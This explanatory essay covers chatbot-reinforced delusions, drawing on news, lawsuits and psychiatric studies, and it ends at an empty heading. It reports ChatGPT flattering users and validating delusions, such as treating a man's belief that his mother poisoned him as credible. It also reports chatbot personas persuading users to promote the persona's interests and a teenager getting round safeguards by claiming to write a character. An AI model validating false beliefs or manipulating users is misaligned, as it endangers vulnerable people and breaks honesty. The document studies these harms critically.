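# Why the detection of chatbot-reinforced delusions depended on extreme cases

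## How chatbot-reinforced delusions came to public notice

A chatbot-reinforced delusion is a fixed false belief that a chatbot's replies strengthen or elaborate. The press usually calls the phenomenon "AI psychosis" or "chatbot psychosis", though neither is a medical diagnosis. Reports became frequent in 2025. Most concerned OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users by late that year. Some users came to believe that the chatbot was conscious or channelled spirits. Others believed that they had made a great discovery, or that enemies were watching them. Some of these users ended up in hospital, and some died.

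The public learned about chatbot-reinforced delusions through cases in which people came to harm. Relatives found conversations on phones, reporters published them, and lawyers attached them to complaints. Neither surveys of ordinary users nor developers' routine measurements revealed the problem. It is therefore unclear whether anyone would have noticed it if the harm had been milder.

One of the best documented cases ended in Greenwich, Connecticut, where police making a welfare check on 5 August 2025 found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, aged 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, aged 56. Soelberg, a former marketing worker at technology firms, had killed his mother and then himself. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe his drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts. Before the killing he talked at length with ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby" and considered his best friend. When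 he wrote that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, ChatGPT treated the story as credible. When he uploaded a Chinese restaurant receipt and asked it to look for hidden messages, it praised his perceptiveness and connected symbols on the receipt with his mother and a demon. In another reply, it put his risk of delusion at "near zero".

Julie Jargon and Sam Kessler published this history in the Wall Street Journal on 29 August, 24 days after the deaths. Soelberg had already made much of the evidence public by posting many of the conversations on Instagram and YouTube, but they became news only because of the killing.

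### Delusion, sycophancy and the long conversation

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change when evidence contradicts it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the proposed condition, uses that definition and lists the manual's usual themes, including persecution, grandeur and "reference", the conviction that ordinary events carry a personal message. A user who accepts a wrong date from a chatbot but drops it when a friend objects is mistaken rather than deluded. Psychosis is a wider term that also includes hallucinations and disordered thought, and several psychiatrists have criticised the phrase "AI psychosis" because the reported cases consist mostly of delusions. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, a psychiatric viewpoint article,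 uses the phrase only as a descriptive label.

Delusions have long borrowed from the media of their time. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* traces this pattern from patients who believed they were receiving messages by radio or television up to the chatbot. Unlike radio and television, a chatbot replies to the person who has the delusion.

The quality of those answers depends on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of merit. Sycophancy follows fairly directly from a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first rate the chatbot's replies, or choose the better of two. The developer trains a second model on those ratings to predict how a person would score a new reply, then adjusts the chatbot until its replies earn high predicted scores. After release, users supply more ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down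 buttons. A thumbs-up records that the user liked a reply but not why, so these ratings push the chatbot toward flattering replies as well as correct ones.

In a joint letter to chatbot companies, 42 US state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) warned that giving too much weight to thumbs-up data can produce a chatbot that validates doubts, fuels anger and urges impulsive actions, without any developer intending it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI's staff traced the problems with an update that the company withdrew within days in April 2025 to a similar cause. They had given too much weight in training to the exchanges that users liked.

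Flattery is usually just a nuisance, but it is hazardous for a person who is forming a delusion. Psychological treatment relies on balancing support with gentle confrontation, and a clinician should not collude with the belief. A chatbot trained for user satisfaction tends to offer support without confrontation.

Long conversations make matters worse. A language model generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far. If a user remarks that a certain pattern of numbers keeps turning up and the chatbot calls it intriguing, the next reply builds on that answer and on the user's bolder follow-up. A few hundred exchanges later, the pattern's importance is a premise of the whole conversation, and a sceptical reply would be inconsistent with everything before it. The user may take each reply as a second opinion, although it derives largely from what the user has typed. OpenAI also acknowledged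 in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Psychiatrists have offered several versions of this account. *Characterizing the spiral*, a narrative review, proposes an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot adopts the user's way of speaking, generates highly personal content, and behaves sycophantically. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally suggest that the user's existing vulnerabilities and patterns of heavy use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and "hallucination", its tendency to produce false statements fluently. Constant availability may also reduce the user's sleep and social contact, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists sleep disturbance and social withdrawal among the risk factors for psychosis that chatbot use could increase. The same review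 describes a test with simulated users in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at.

*Characterizing the spiral* states that no reported case has established that chatbots cause delusions. A person sliding into psychosis will talk about it to whoever is available, and a chatbot always is. The paper adds that most cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment, so a reader often cannot tell whether the case involves a first psychotic episode, the worsening of an existing illness, or an odd belief that falls short of either. The case reports support, at most, the claim that chatbots reinforced delusions, and in many of them the word "delusion" itself comes from a journalist or a lawyer.

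The public record on chatbots and delusions consists almost entirely of extreme cases, in which a user's outcome is rare and severe enough to attract notice by itself, such as a death, a hospital admission or an arrest. It contains little about diffuse influence, which is a change in the beliefs or choices of many users that is too small in any one of them for anyone to notice. For example, if a chatbot left a million people slightly surer of a grievance against a brother or a boss, a coroner or a court would have nothing to examine.

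### The first warnings

The hypothesis came before most of the cases. In the November 2023 issue of *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He thought they might, but this was a conjecture, and he had no series of patients to support it.

Two incidents had already reached the newspapers by then, one because of an arrest and the other because of a death. In July 2023 British prosecutors suggested in court that a chatbot on the companion app Replika had encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police had arrested at Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow and a plan to kill the Queen. In Belgium a man in his thirties killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. He had come to believe that he could give his life in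 exchange for AI saving the planet. His widow gave the chat logs to the press.

OpenAI's first sign of the problem was a wave of puzzling emails that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other company leaders received in March 2025. The senders described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them better than any person had and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman forwarded the emails to several of his deputies and told them to find out what was going on. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had alerted the company to the behaviour as something new.

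These emails deserve some weight because they were an early signal that did not depend on a death or a hospital stay. But they did depend on users being delighted enough with the product to write to a chief executive about it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company did not yet search conversations for psychological distress, so it could not readily tell whether the emails came from a few eccentric users or reflected a wider problem.

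Other people complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In October 2025 the magazine Wired reported that about 200 complaints to the agency mentioned ChatGPT, and that seven of them described delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. A mother in Utah filed one of the seven on behalf of her son in March 2025, the same month as the emails to Altman. Most of the other complaints were about ordinary matters such as subscriptions, so the seven were easy to miss for anyone who wasn't looking for them.

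Next, during the spring of 2025, people described on social media forums how a partner or friend had taken up strange beliefs after weeks of talking with a chatbot. Miles Klee's article in Rolling Stone on 4 May 2025, about people losing loved ones to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies", gave such accounts a national audience.

### Reporters, clinicians and a support group

Within four months of Klee's article, newspapers were covering the subject regularly. On 10 June 2025 the website Futurism reported on users who had developed severe delusions. On 13 June Kashmir Hill of the New York Times published the story of Eugene Torres, a New York accountant whom ChatGPT had assured that he was living in a simulated reality like the hero of *The Matrix*. Futurism reported on 28 June that some users had been committed to hospital or jailed. The Wall Street Journal followed on 20 July with the story of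 a man whose delusions ChatGPT had made worse, according to its own later output. On 8 August Hill and Dylan Freedman described how Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had come to believe that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. ChatGPT had advised him to warn national security agencies.

By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The figure is best read as a minimum, since it includes only people whom reporters could find. It has no denominator, so it gives no rate, and it covers all kinds of mental health crises, not just delusions. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review of press coverage, found that journalists across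 the media likewise portrayed rare but severe crises after intensive conversations. This is to be expected, since reporters seldom cover mild crises.

Clinicians mostly reported cases after journalists did. When Østergaard returned to his hypothesis in August 2025, he cited numerous emails from chatbot users, their relatives and journalists, most of them anecdotes about delusions, and called for systematic research. That year Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. Psychiatrists at the same university also published a detailed case of a woman with no history of psychosis who believed she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot.

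Full transcripts remained scarce in the medical literature. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes itself as among the first published case reports to include the chatbot's side of the conversation. The patient had turned to a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience, and it reframed his symptoms as an AI-enhanced spiritual awakening. This idea then made up a considerable part of his manic delusions. Because drugs contributed to his illness, the report shows how a chatbot can elaborate a delusion but leaves open what started it. The wider academic literature was also thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented users.

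People who had been through such episodes, and their families, also began to organise. The Human Line Project, a support group that started in 2025, had members from 22 countries by March 2026, and more than 60 per cent of them said they had no history of mental illness. That share may not hold generally, because members chose to join and reported their own histories. People with a long psychiatric record may also have less reason to blame a chatbot, and so to look for such a group. If the share did hold generally, it would count against the idea that chatbots only disturb people who are already ill.

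### Lawsuits and the attorneys general

Litigation began in October 2024, when the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk with invented personalities. Her son had killed himself that February after forming an intense attachment to one of them. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to go forward. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine of California brought the first suit against OpenAI over a death. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April at 16, and they filed his conversations with ChatGPT as evidence.

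Seven more suits were filed on 6 November 2025. Four concerned people who had died: Zane Shamblin, aged 23; Amaurie Lacey, 17; Joshua Enneking, 26; and Joe Ceccanti, 48. Brooks, Hannah Madden, 32, and Jacob Irwin, 30, sued on their own behalf. In filings for the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers attributed all these harms, and Raine's death, to GPT-4o, then the default version of ChatGPT. They blamed its stored memory of personal details, its humanlike manner and its sycophancy, and wrote that they were investigating dozens more potential claims. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits in one proceeding. The bank that administers Suzanne Adams's estate brought one of the added cases.

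Filings continued through 2026. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported that a California man with bipolar disorder sued that summer, alleging that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In July, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported a suit over the death of an Alabama woman who had walked onto an interstate highway the year before. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had stoked her religious delusions. On 16 October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. Hill had hoped to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. The third suit concerns Mathias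 Habib, who died by suicide at 15.

All of these are allegations by one side. OpenAI called Adam Raine's death devastating and denied responsibility for it. It said he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, got round its safeguards by saying he was building a character, and received more than 100 referrals to crisis services and trusted people. Judges have so far ruled on procedure in these cases. Murphy's order settled where the Californian suits would proceed. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a separate suit by Soelberg's own estate. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that the known risks may differ between harm to others and self-harm. Neither decision determined whether ChatGPT caused a delusion or a death.

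State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in the United States, acted at about the same time as the first suits. On 25 August 2025, one day before the Raines sued, 44 of them sent the industry a letter on child safety through the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). The December letter, from 42 attorneys general to OpenAI, Google, Meta and ten other addressees, was about delusions. They used "delusional output" to mean a false or misleading reply from a chatbot, including one that presents the chatbot as a living being, rather than the user's state of mind. They asked for safety tests before release, recalls, on-screen warnings and published statistics on complaints about sycophancy. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes.

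The footnotes to that letter show that the Attorneys General took most of its cases from the press. They cite Reuters, two local television stations and National Public Radio for four of the five deadly incidents listed, and a court order for the fifth, Setzer's death. For the hospital stays and delusional spirals further down the list, they cite the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and a *Psychology Today* column. Many of their offices had also received complaints directly, which the letter mentions in connection with children. The channels were therefore much less independent than their number suggests, because reporters found a case, officials and lawyers took it up, and psychiatric reviews then drew on the same reports.

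### How long it took for cases to surface

The table lists eight cases with known dates, from which the delay between the harm and its publicity can be calculated. "Public" means the day by which a news report or lawsuit had connected the harm with a chatbot. The chatbot was ChatGPT unless the table names another product.

| Case | Harm | Public | Delay | Who noticed, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
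| Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, New Jersey (Meta's "Big sis Billie") | Died 28 March 2025 from a fall on his way to meet the chatbot | 14 August 2025 | 4½ months | Family and a Reuters reporter; chat messages |
| Adam Raine, 16, California (suicide; no delusion reported) | Died 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 4½ months | Parents, who searched his phone; chat logs |
| Man of 35, Florida | Police shot him on 25 April 2025 | By 20 June 2025 | 8 weeks at most | Father; chat messages |
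| Eugene Torres, New York | Delusional spiral, spring 2025 | 13 June 2025 | Weeks | Torres and a reporter; his conversations |
| Allan Brooks, Toronto | Delusional spiral, spring 2025 | 8 August 2025 | Two months or more | Brooks and two reporters; his conversations |
| Woman of 29, Alabama | Died June 2025 | By 20 July 2026 | About 13 months | Plaintiffs in a lawsuit; chat messages |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, and Suzanne Adams, 83, Connecticut | Died 5 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | 24 days | Two reporters; videos he had posted |
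| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 (Google's Gemini) | Died 2 October 2025 | By 4 March 2026 | 5 months | Father; conversations with the app |

In half of these cases, more than four months passed before the press reported the chatbot's role. When the New York Times ran its first long account on 13 June 2025, Wongbandue and Raine had both been dead for two months or more, and no newspaper had yet linked either death to a chatbot. Reports came soonest where the conversations were already public, as with Soelberg, or where the user survived and could give his own account, as Torres did. They took longer where a grieving family first had to find the conversations and then a lawyer.

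The true delays are longer than the table shows, because it counts from the death or crisis, when the belief had usually been growing for weeks or months, and because it includes only cases that somebody noticed. In February 2025, a 29-year-old American woman killed herself after months of talking to a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. Her parents discovered the conversations five months after her death. If they had never opened them, her death would have been recorded as a suicide with no known link to a chatbot, and no one can count how many other deaths have been recorded that way.

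### Suicides without a delusion

Neither that woman's parents nor the Raines have described a delusion. The Raines' son knew what he was planning, and their complaint is that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The press often classes such deaths as AI psychosis, and the lawyers have done so too. In the summaries before the Superior Court of California, they described all eight plaintiffs or their dead relatives, including Raine, as suffering from "AI-related delusional disorder". The known facts support that wording in only some of the suits. Ceccanti had been in hospital with a psychotic episode before he went back to ChatGPT, gave up therapy and died. The published accounts of Shamblin, Lacey and Enneking describe despair and a chatbot that went along with it, but no fixed false belief.

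Later cases also need to be sorted by whether they involve delusions. Habib's parents say that ChatGPT persuaded their 15-year-old son that life was suffering and death was freedom. Philosophers have held that belief, and it does not meet the definition of a delusion. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, published by CBS News in June 2026, reports a mother's suit alleging that the chatbot's design led to a suicide. Other deaths involve bad medical advice. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, published by Law360, describes an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the medication that kept her alive. In a case that doctors published in 2025, a 60-year-old man did become paranoid and hallucinate, but the cause was bromide poisoning. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide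 for three months after consulting ChatGPT.

Delusions were harder to detect than suicidal intent. Software can search for words about suicide, but a man who believes he has discovered a new mathematics mostly sounds happy, and his messages look much like those of a satisfied customer. The emails that Altman received in March 2025 were of this second kind. Counting suicides together with delusions makes delusions look both deadlier and easier to find than they were.

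Both groups came to notice in the same way, however. Nearly every case had an event with a date, such as a death, a hospital admission or, for Torres and Brooks, the moment when they stopped believing and looked for someone to tell. The chatbot app had saved the conversation, and someone with a reason to read it did so, usually a parent, a spouse or a reporter, and sometimes an official. After a man in Readfield, Maine, killed his wife in February 2025, a state forensic psychologist testified that the man had used ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and had come to believe that she was part machine.

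A case that lacked any one of these was unlikely to become known. Conversations couldn't be published if the user had deleted them or if nobody unlocked the phone. The event mattered most, because it led people to look for the conversations. A user who grew a little more certain each month that his colleagues were plotting against him, but who kept his job and his marriage, gave his family no reason to read his conversations.

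## Four views on whether extreme cases were needed

Commentators hold four main views on whether anyone could have detected the milder cases without first seeing the deaths and hospital stays. On the necessity view, only extreme cases could have revealed the harm, because ordinary users don't notice it or object to it. On the neglect view, developers could have measured the harm earlier but didn't try to. On the alarm view, any influence on many people pushes some of them to extremes, so somebody will always notice it. On the rarity view, extreme cases reflect rare vulnerability and reveal little about ordinary users.

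Some of these positions are compatible. A psychiatrist could believe that chatbots endanger only fragile people and also that OpenAI should have been counting them. But each leads to a different conclusion about a widely used chatbot that produces no conspicuous cases.

### The necessity view

The argument concerns people who suffer only a little harm, and it has three premises.

1. Mild harm leaves no event. Nobody dies or goes to hospital, so nobody opens the conversations.
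2. Users approve of the replies that harm them. They rate those replies well and keep coming back, so neither ratings nor complaints reveal a problem.
3. The cause is hard to assign. A user who has become more isolated or more suspicious could have changed for many reasons besides the chatbot.

If all three hold, only harm too severe to overlook will lead anyone to the chatbot.

Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* describes a mild case. A friend of the writer, whom the article calls Amanda, was dating a man who had said he couldn't commit to anything serious. For four months she asked ChatGPT why he still behaved as if he were serious. It told her that he was probably putting up a false boundary and that his conduct reflected his true feelings. Amanda had no breakdown, and the story became public only because her friend wrote about it.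 She might also have stayed with the man without ChatGPT's encouragement, which is the difficulty described in the third premise.

OpenAI's own procedures support the second premise. The company runs A/B tests, which give a new version to some users and compare their behaviour and ratings with those of the rest. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, it judged the results by aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A chatbot that misleads people pleasantly can do well on all of these.

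*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the fullest account of why vivid incidents draw attention away from slow harm. Its first reason is salience. A dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a gradual change in a user's confidence or openness to other views leaves nothing comparable to examine. The second is attribution. Users bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to the chatbot, so if a lonely user becomes lonelier, the chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have driven the user to the chatbot, or both. The third is measurement. A test of replies has a clear target and a repeatable score, but researchers studying people must decide which outcome to track, for how long and against what baseline. An average over all users can also hide a subgroup that is doing badly.

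Li and colleagues call the result "trajectory neglect". By this they mean that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use when it prioritizes vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account, and the person finds it harder to consider alternatives. A reviewer who sampled single replies would pass them all. Li and colleagues offer this as a scenario to investigate and do not report having observed it.

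Their thesis is narrower than the necessity view. They do not rank slow harms above catastrophic ones or treat every change in a user as damage, since good advice changes people too. They think slow harm is detectable, but write that the difficulties raise the effort needed to find it, and they ask for studies that follow users over time. They therefore accept something close to the first and third premises but reject the conclusion.

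The second premise is the most doubtful as it stands, because many users did object to flattery. OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately about its April 2025 update, and the company withdrew it within days. But users can be irritated by flattery without recognising that it is harmful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions of ChatGPT, found that many saw the flattery as a nuisance that wasted time and lowered the chatbot's credibility. Only about 1.4 per cent of the discussion concerned addiction. Moreover, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the company made a milder version from late March the default again, though Altman counted that version among the excessively sycophantic ones too. The premise is more plausible if it is limited to influence that users find agreeable or do not recognise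 as flattery.

On the necessity view, a system that influenced many people without producing extreme cases would go unnoticed, so the absence of scandal would be no evidence of safety. After the April withdrawal, Esben Kran, founder of the AI safety research firm Apart Research, worried in VentureBeat's *Darkness rising* that companies would learn to build in the same behaviour more competently, "without the public noticing". The necessity view does not require such intent, because a company that sincerely removed whatever led to the crises could leave the milder effects in place, and would then lose its only means of learning about them. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly predicts that companies will find ways to suppress the visible symptoms while the underlying cause remains.

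### The neglect view

Former OpenAI employees have made much of the public case for the neglect view. Its premises are historical.

1. The harm was foreseeable, and some people foresaw it.
2. Developers had, or could cheaply have built, the means to measure it.
3. They did not do so because they gave other work priority.

It would follow that extreme cases were merely the way in which the harm happened to become known.

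Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, gave the first premise its best-known wording when she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She also told them that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, she was alarmed that people in poor mental health were relying on OpenAI's language model. She tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, recalled distraught users of the companion app Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology. They had written on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

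These statements show that staff foresaw emotional dependence and dangerous advice to people in distress, but they are weaker evidence that anyone at the company foresaw a chatbot talking a user into a false belief. Østergaard did raise that possibility in his 2023 editorial, but few people read it. According to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, the editorial drew about 100 views a month until the spring of 2025, when monthly traffic rose above 1,300. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Will AI make us crazy?* (2023) observed that mental health experts were interested in AI mostly as a tool for identifying and treating mental illness, and that few people in health care or technology were asking whether it might cause any. All of this is compatible with the neglect view, which would lead one to expect that hardly anyone would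 follow up a published warning.

Adler defended the second premise in an October 2025 opinion article for the New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He argued that researchers had known about sycophancy for years and that a developer could check for it with less than ten dollars of computing. He also called mental health harms visible and measurable, unlike future dangers such as AI systems that deceive people. OpenAI has conceded part of the point. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying that it had discussed the risk for some time but had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy.

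However, a simple test for sycophancy measures only the chatbot's replies. It can show that a model flatters users, but not how many of them come to believe the flattery or what they do next. Adler recognizes the limits of testing in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, where he writes that OpenAI should have had such tests but calls this "only part of the story" and asks what they would have shown. Measuring the harm itself would have required following users over weeks, the more laborious kind of study that Li and colleagues have in mind.

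One episode bears on the third premise. After OpenAI ran a study of ChatGPT use with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea was set aside until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Researchers had therefore measured ChatGPT use and proposed a practical change before the scandal, but the company acted only after the extreme cases. This supports the neglect view about detection and something closer to the necessity view about action.

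Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, suggest that regulators log mental health harms linked to AI much as they already log the side effects of medicines. This can reveal a drug's side effects even when each report is unremarkable, because somebody collects and compares the reports. But a patient or doctor has to suspect the product first, so the method would work better for a manic episode than for a slightly stronger grudge.

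On the neglect view, the effects of a system that produced no extreme cases would stay hidden only until someone measured them. A lack of reported harm would then be informative if a competent investigator had looked for it and found none. It also matters who investigates. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, so a developer could detect diffuse influence without the public learning of it.

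### The alarm view

Nobody seems to have defended the alarm view in full in print, though several writers accept its starting point. The argument runs as follows.

1. Beliefs and vulnerabilities lie on a continuum, with no gap between the ordinary user and the deluded one.
2. A chatbot that shifts the beliefs of many users also shifts those who are already near the far end, and in the same direction.
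3. Among hundreds of millions of users, some are so near the edge that even a small push carries them over it.
4. Their crises bring them to hospitals, courts and newspapers, where somebody makes the connection with the chatbot.

If this is correct, no chatbot can influence a whole population unnoticed, because its effects on the people most vulnerable to delusion would alert everyone else.

The continuum view has the most support. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) describe clinical cases of AI-associated delusion as "the visible extreme of a continuous distribution of population-level phenomena" and call them sentinel events, meaning cases that point to a wider process. To them, the milder form is a loosening of people's ordinary sense of what counts as a mind, as evidence or as a meaningful coincidence. Au Yeung and colleagues discuss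 a spectrum from small psychological shifts to overt illness. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes of an "unbroken continuum" from the eccentric to the floridly psychotic.

None of these writers concludes that wide influence always becomes apparent. Pollak and colleagues infer a milder effect on many people from the severe cases. The alarm view depends on the converse, that a mild effect on many people always produces severe cases, which does not follow from their argument. Pollak and colleagues accept that in some people the shift may stay entirely below the clinical threshold and may even feel positive. They propose the continuum but have not measured it. They describe the sycophantic period of April 2025 as an unintentional natural experiment, but note that nobody has yet quantified any resulting rise in cases.

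The second premise fails if the influence doesn't push people toward illness. Chatbots that made people more suspicious would push some of them toward paranoia, but chatbots that made people slightly fonder of one brand or political party would have no obvious way of putting anyone in hospital. Even strong influence can stop short of illness. Zvi's *AI Craziness Notes* summarises Adele Lopez's analysis of chatbot personas that persuade users to promote the persona's apparent interests, for example by founding discussion forums or campaigning for AI rights. Most of these cases involved no psychosis. Observers could study them because the users set up public forums and websites, but an equally persuaded user who told nobody would not have been found.

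The fourth premise is also weak, since many of the known cases took months to surface, and some surfaced only because relatives found the conversations.

Someone who accepted the alarm view would conclude that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and no extreme cases had little influence on its users' beliefs. This is the only one of the four views on which the absence of extreme cases is good evidence of safety by itself. If the view is wrong, a regulator who relied on it would clear as safe the systems whose influence was hardest to see.

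### The rarity view

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has repeatedly made the rarity view's central claim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2025 he wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage" of users, those who were mentally fragile. In a post that August, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he wrote that most users can keep a clear line between reality and fiction but a small percentage cannot. He later answered criticism from Elon Musk by saying that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and some of them may be in very fragile mental states, as Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*.

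A fuller version of the argument would have these premises:

1. Psychosis mostly arises from vulnerabilities that a person had before using a chatbot, such as genetic risk or an existing illness.
2. Such people are a small minority, but a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many of them, and some will fall ill while using it whatever it replies.
3. The chatbot's effect depends on the vulnerability, so what happens to these users cannot be extrapolated to the rest.

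Some arithmetic supports the second premise. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about 3 per cent of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 24 million people. If their first episodes were spread evenly over sixty years, about 400,000 would occur each year with no contribution from chatbots. A few hundred known cases is therefore not a surprising number, and the evidence against the chatbots is in the content of the conversations.

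Many psychiatrists favour the first premise. Those who spoke to TIME saw familiar vulnerabilities in a new context rather than a new disorder, and cautioned that patients without a diagnosis may have had undetected risk factors. Joseph Pierre of the University of California, San Francisco, said that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing problems. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that he added that they can also occur in people with no such history, typically when someone uses a chatbot for hours at the expense of company, sleep or even food.

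Alexander tried to quantify this by surveying 4,156 readers of his blog about people close to them. Of the 60 relevant cases he could classify, 38 involved a previous psychotic illness or another major risk factor, and only 6 involved someone with no known risk factor who had become fully psychotic. He estimated that cases like these 6 occur in roughly 1 in 100,000 people a year. The other 16 fit the rarity view less well, because they involved people with no known risk factors who had picked up odd ideas from a chatbot but otherwise remained mostly normal. Alexander notes that his method can count only cases severe enough for friends to notice.

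Research on social media offers some support for the third premise. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a study by Enders and colleagues in which frequent users expressed more conspiracy beliefs, but only if they were already disposed to see conspiracies behind events.

Critics have several objections to this view. One is that vulnerable people may not be so rare. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5 to 15 per cent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking, which would mean 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Proneness is much milder than illness, but on these figures the "very small percentage" looks more like a sizeable part of the public. Another objection concerns the appeal to undetected risk factors. If a clinician may assume a hidden vulnerability in every patient with a clean record, no case could ever count against the first premise.

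Østergaard thinks that the known cases are a fraction of the total. His group screened the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. In Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania*, he called these "only the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down. He is probably right that harm is more common among people with mental illness than the records show, but all of these patients were already receiving psychiatric care, so the study leaves open how often chatbots harm other people. His group also stresses that the study does not prove causation.

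*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) raises a theoretical objection that goes further. It simulates a user who revises every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even this user can spiral into confidence in a false belief, because the evidence comes from a source biased toward agreement. Flawed reasoning by the user is therefore not strictly necessary. The simulation does not show how often such spirals happen to real people, who also talk to friends and read other things.

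Altman worries about more than rare vulnerability. In the August post he called encouraging a delusion "an extreme case" in which it is fairly clear what to do, and wrote that his biggest worries were "more subtle". One of them, according to Digital Watch's *Altman warns of harmful AI use after model backlash*, was advice that quietly undermines a user's long-term well-being. Fortune (2025) reports that he was most unsettled by the almost imperceptible cultural shift that spreads when millions of people talk to the same system every day. He gave the trivial example of ChatGPT's cadence and its overuse of em dashes.

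This combination is consistent. On the rarity view, a chatbot without extreme cases either handles fragile users well or has few of them. That would be an achievement, but it would be almost no evidence of the chatbot's effect on ordinary users, good or bad.

### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

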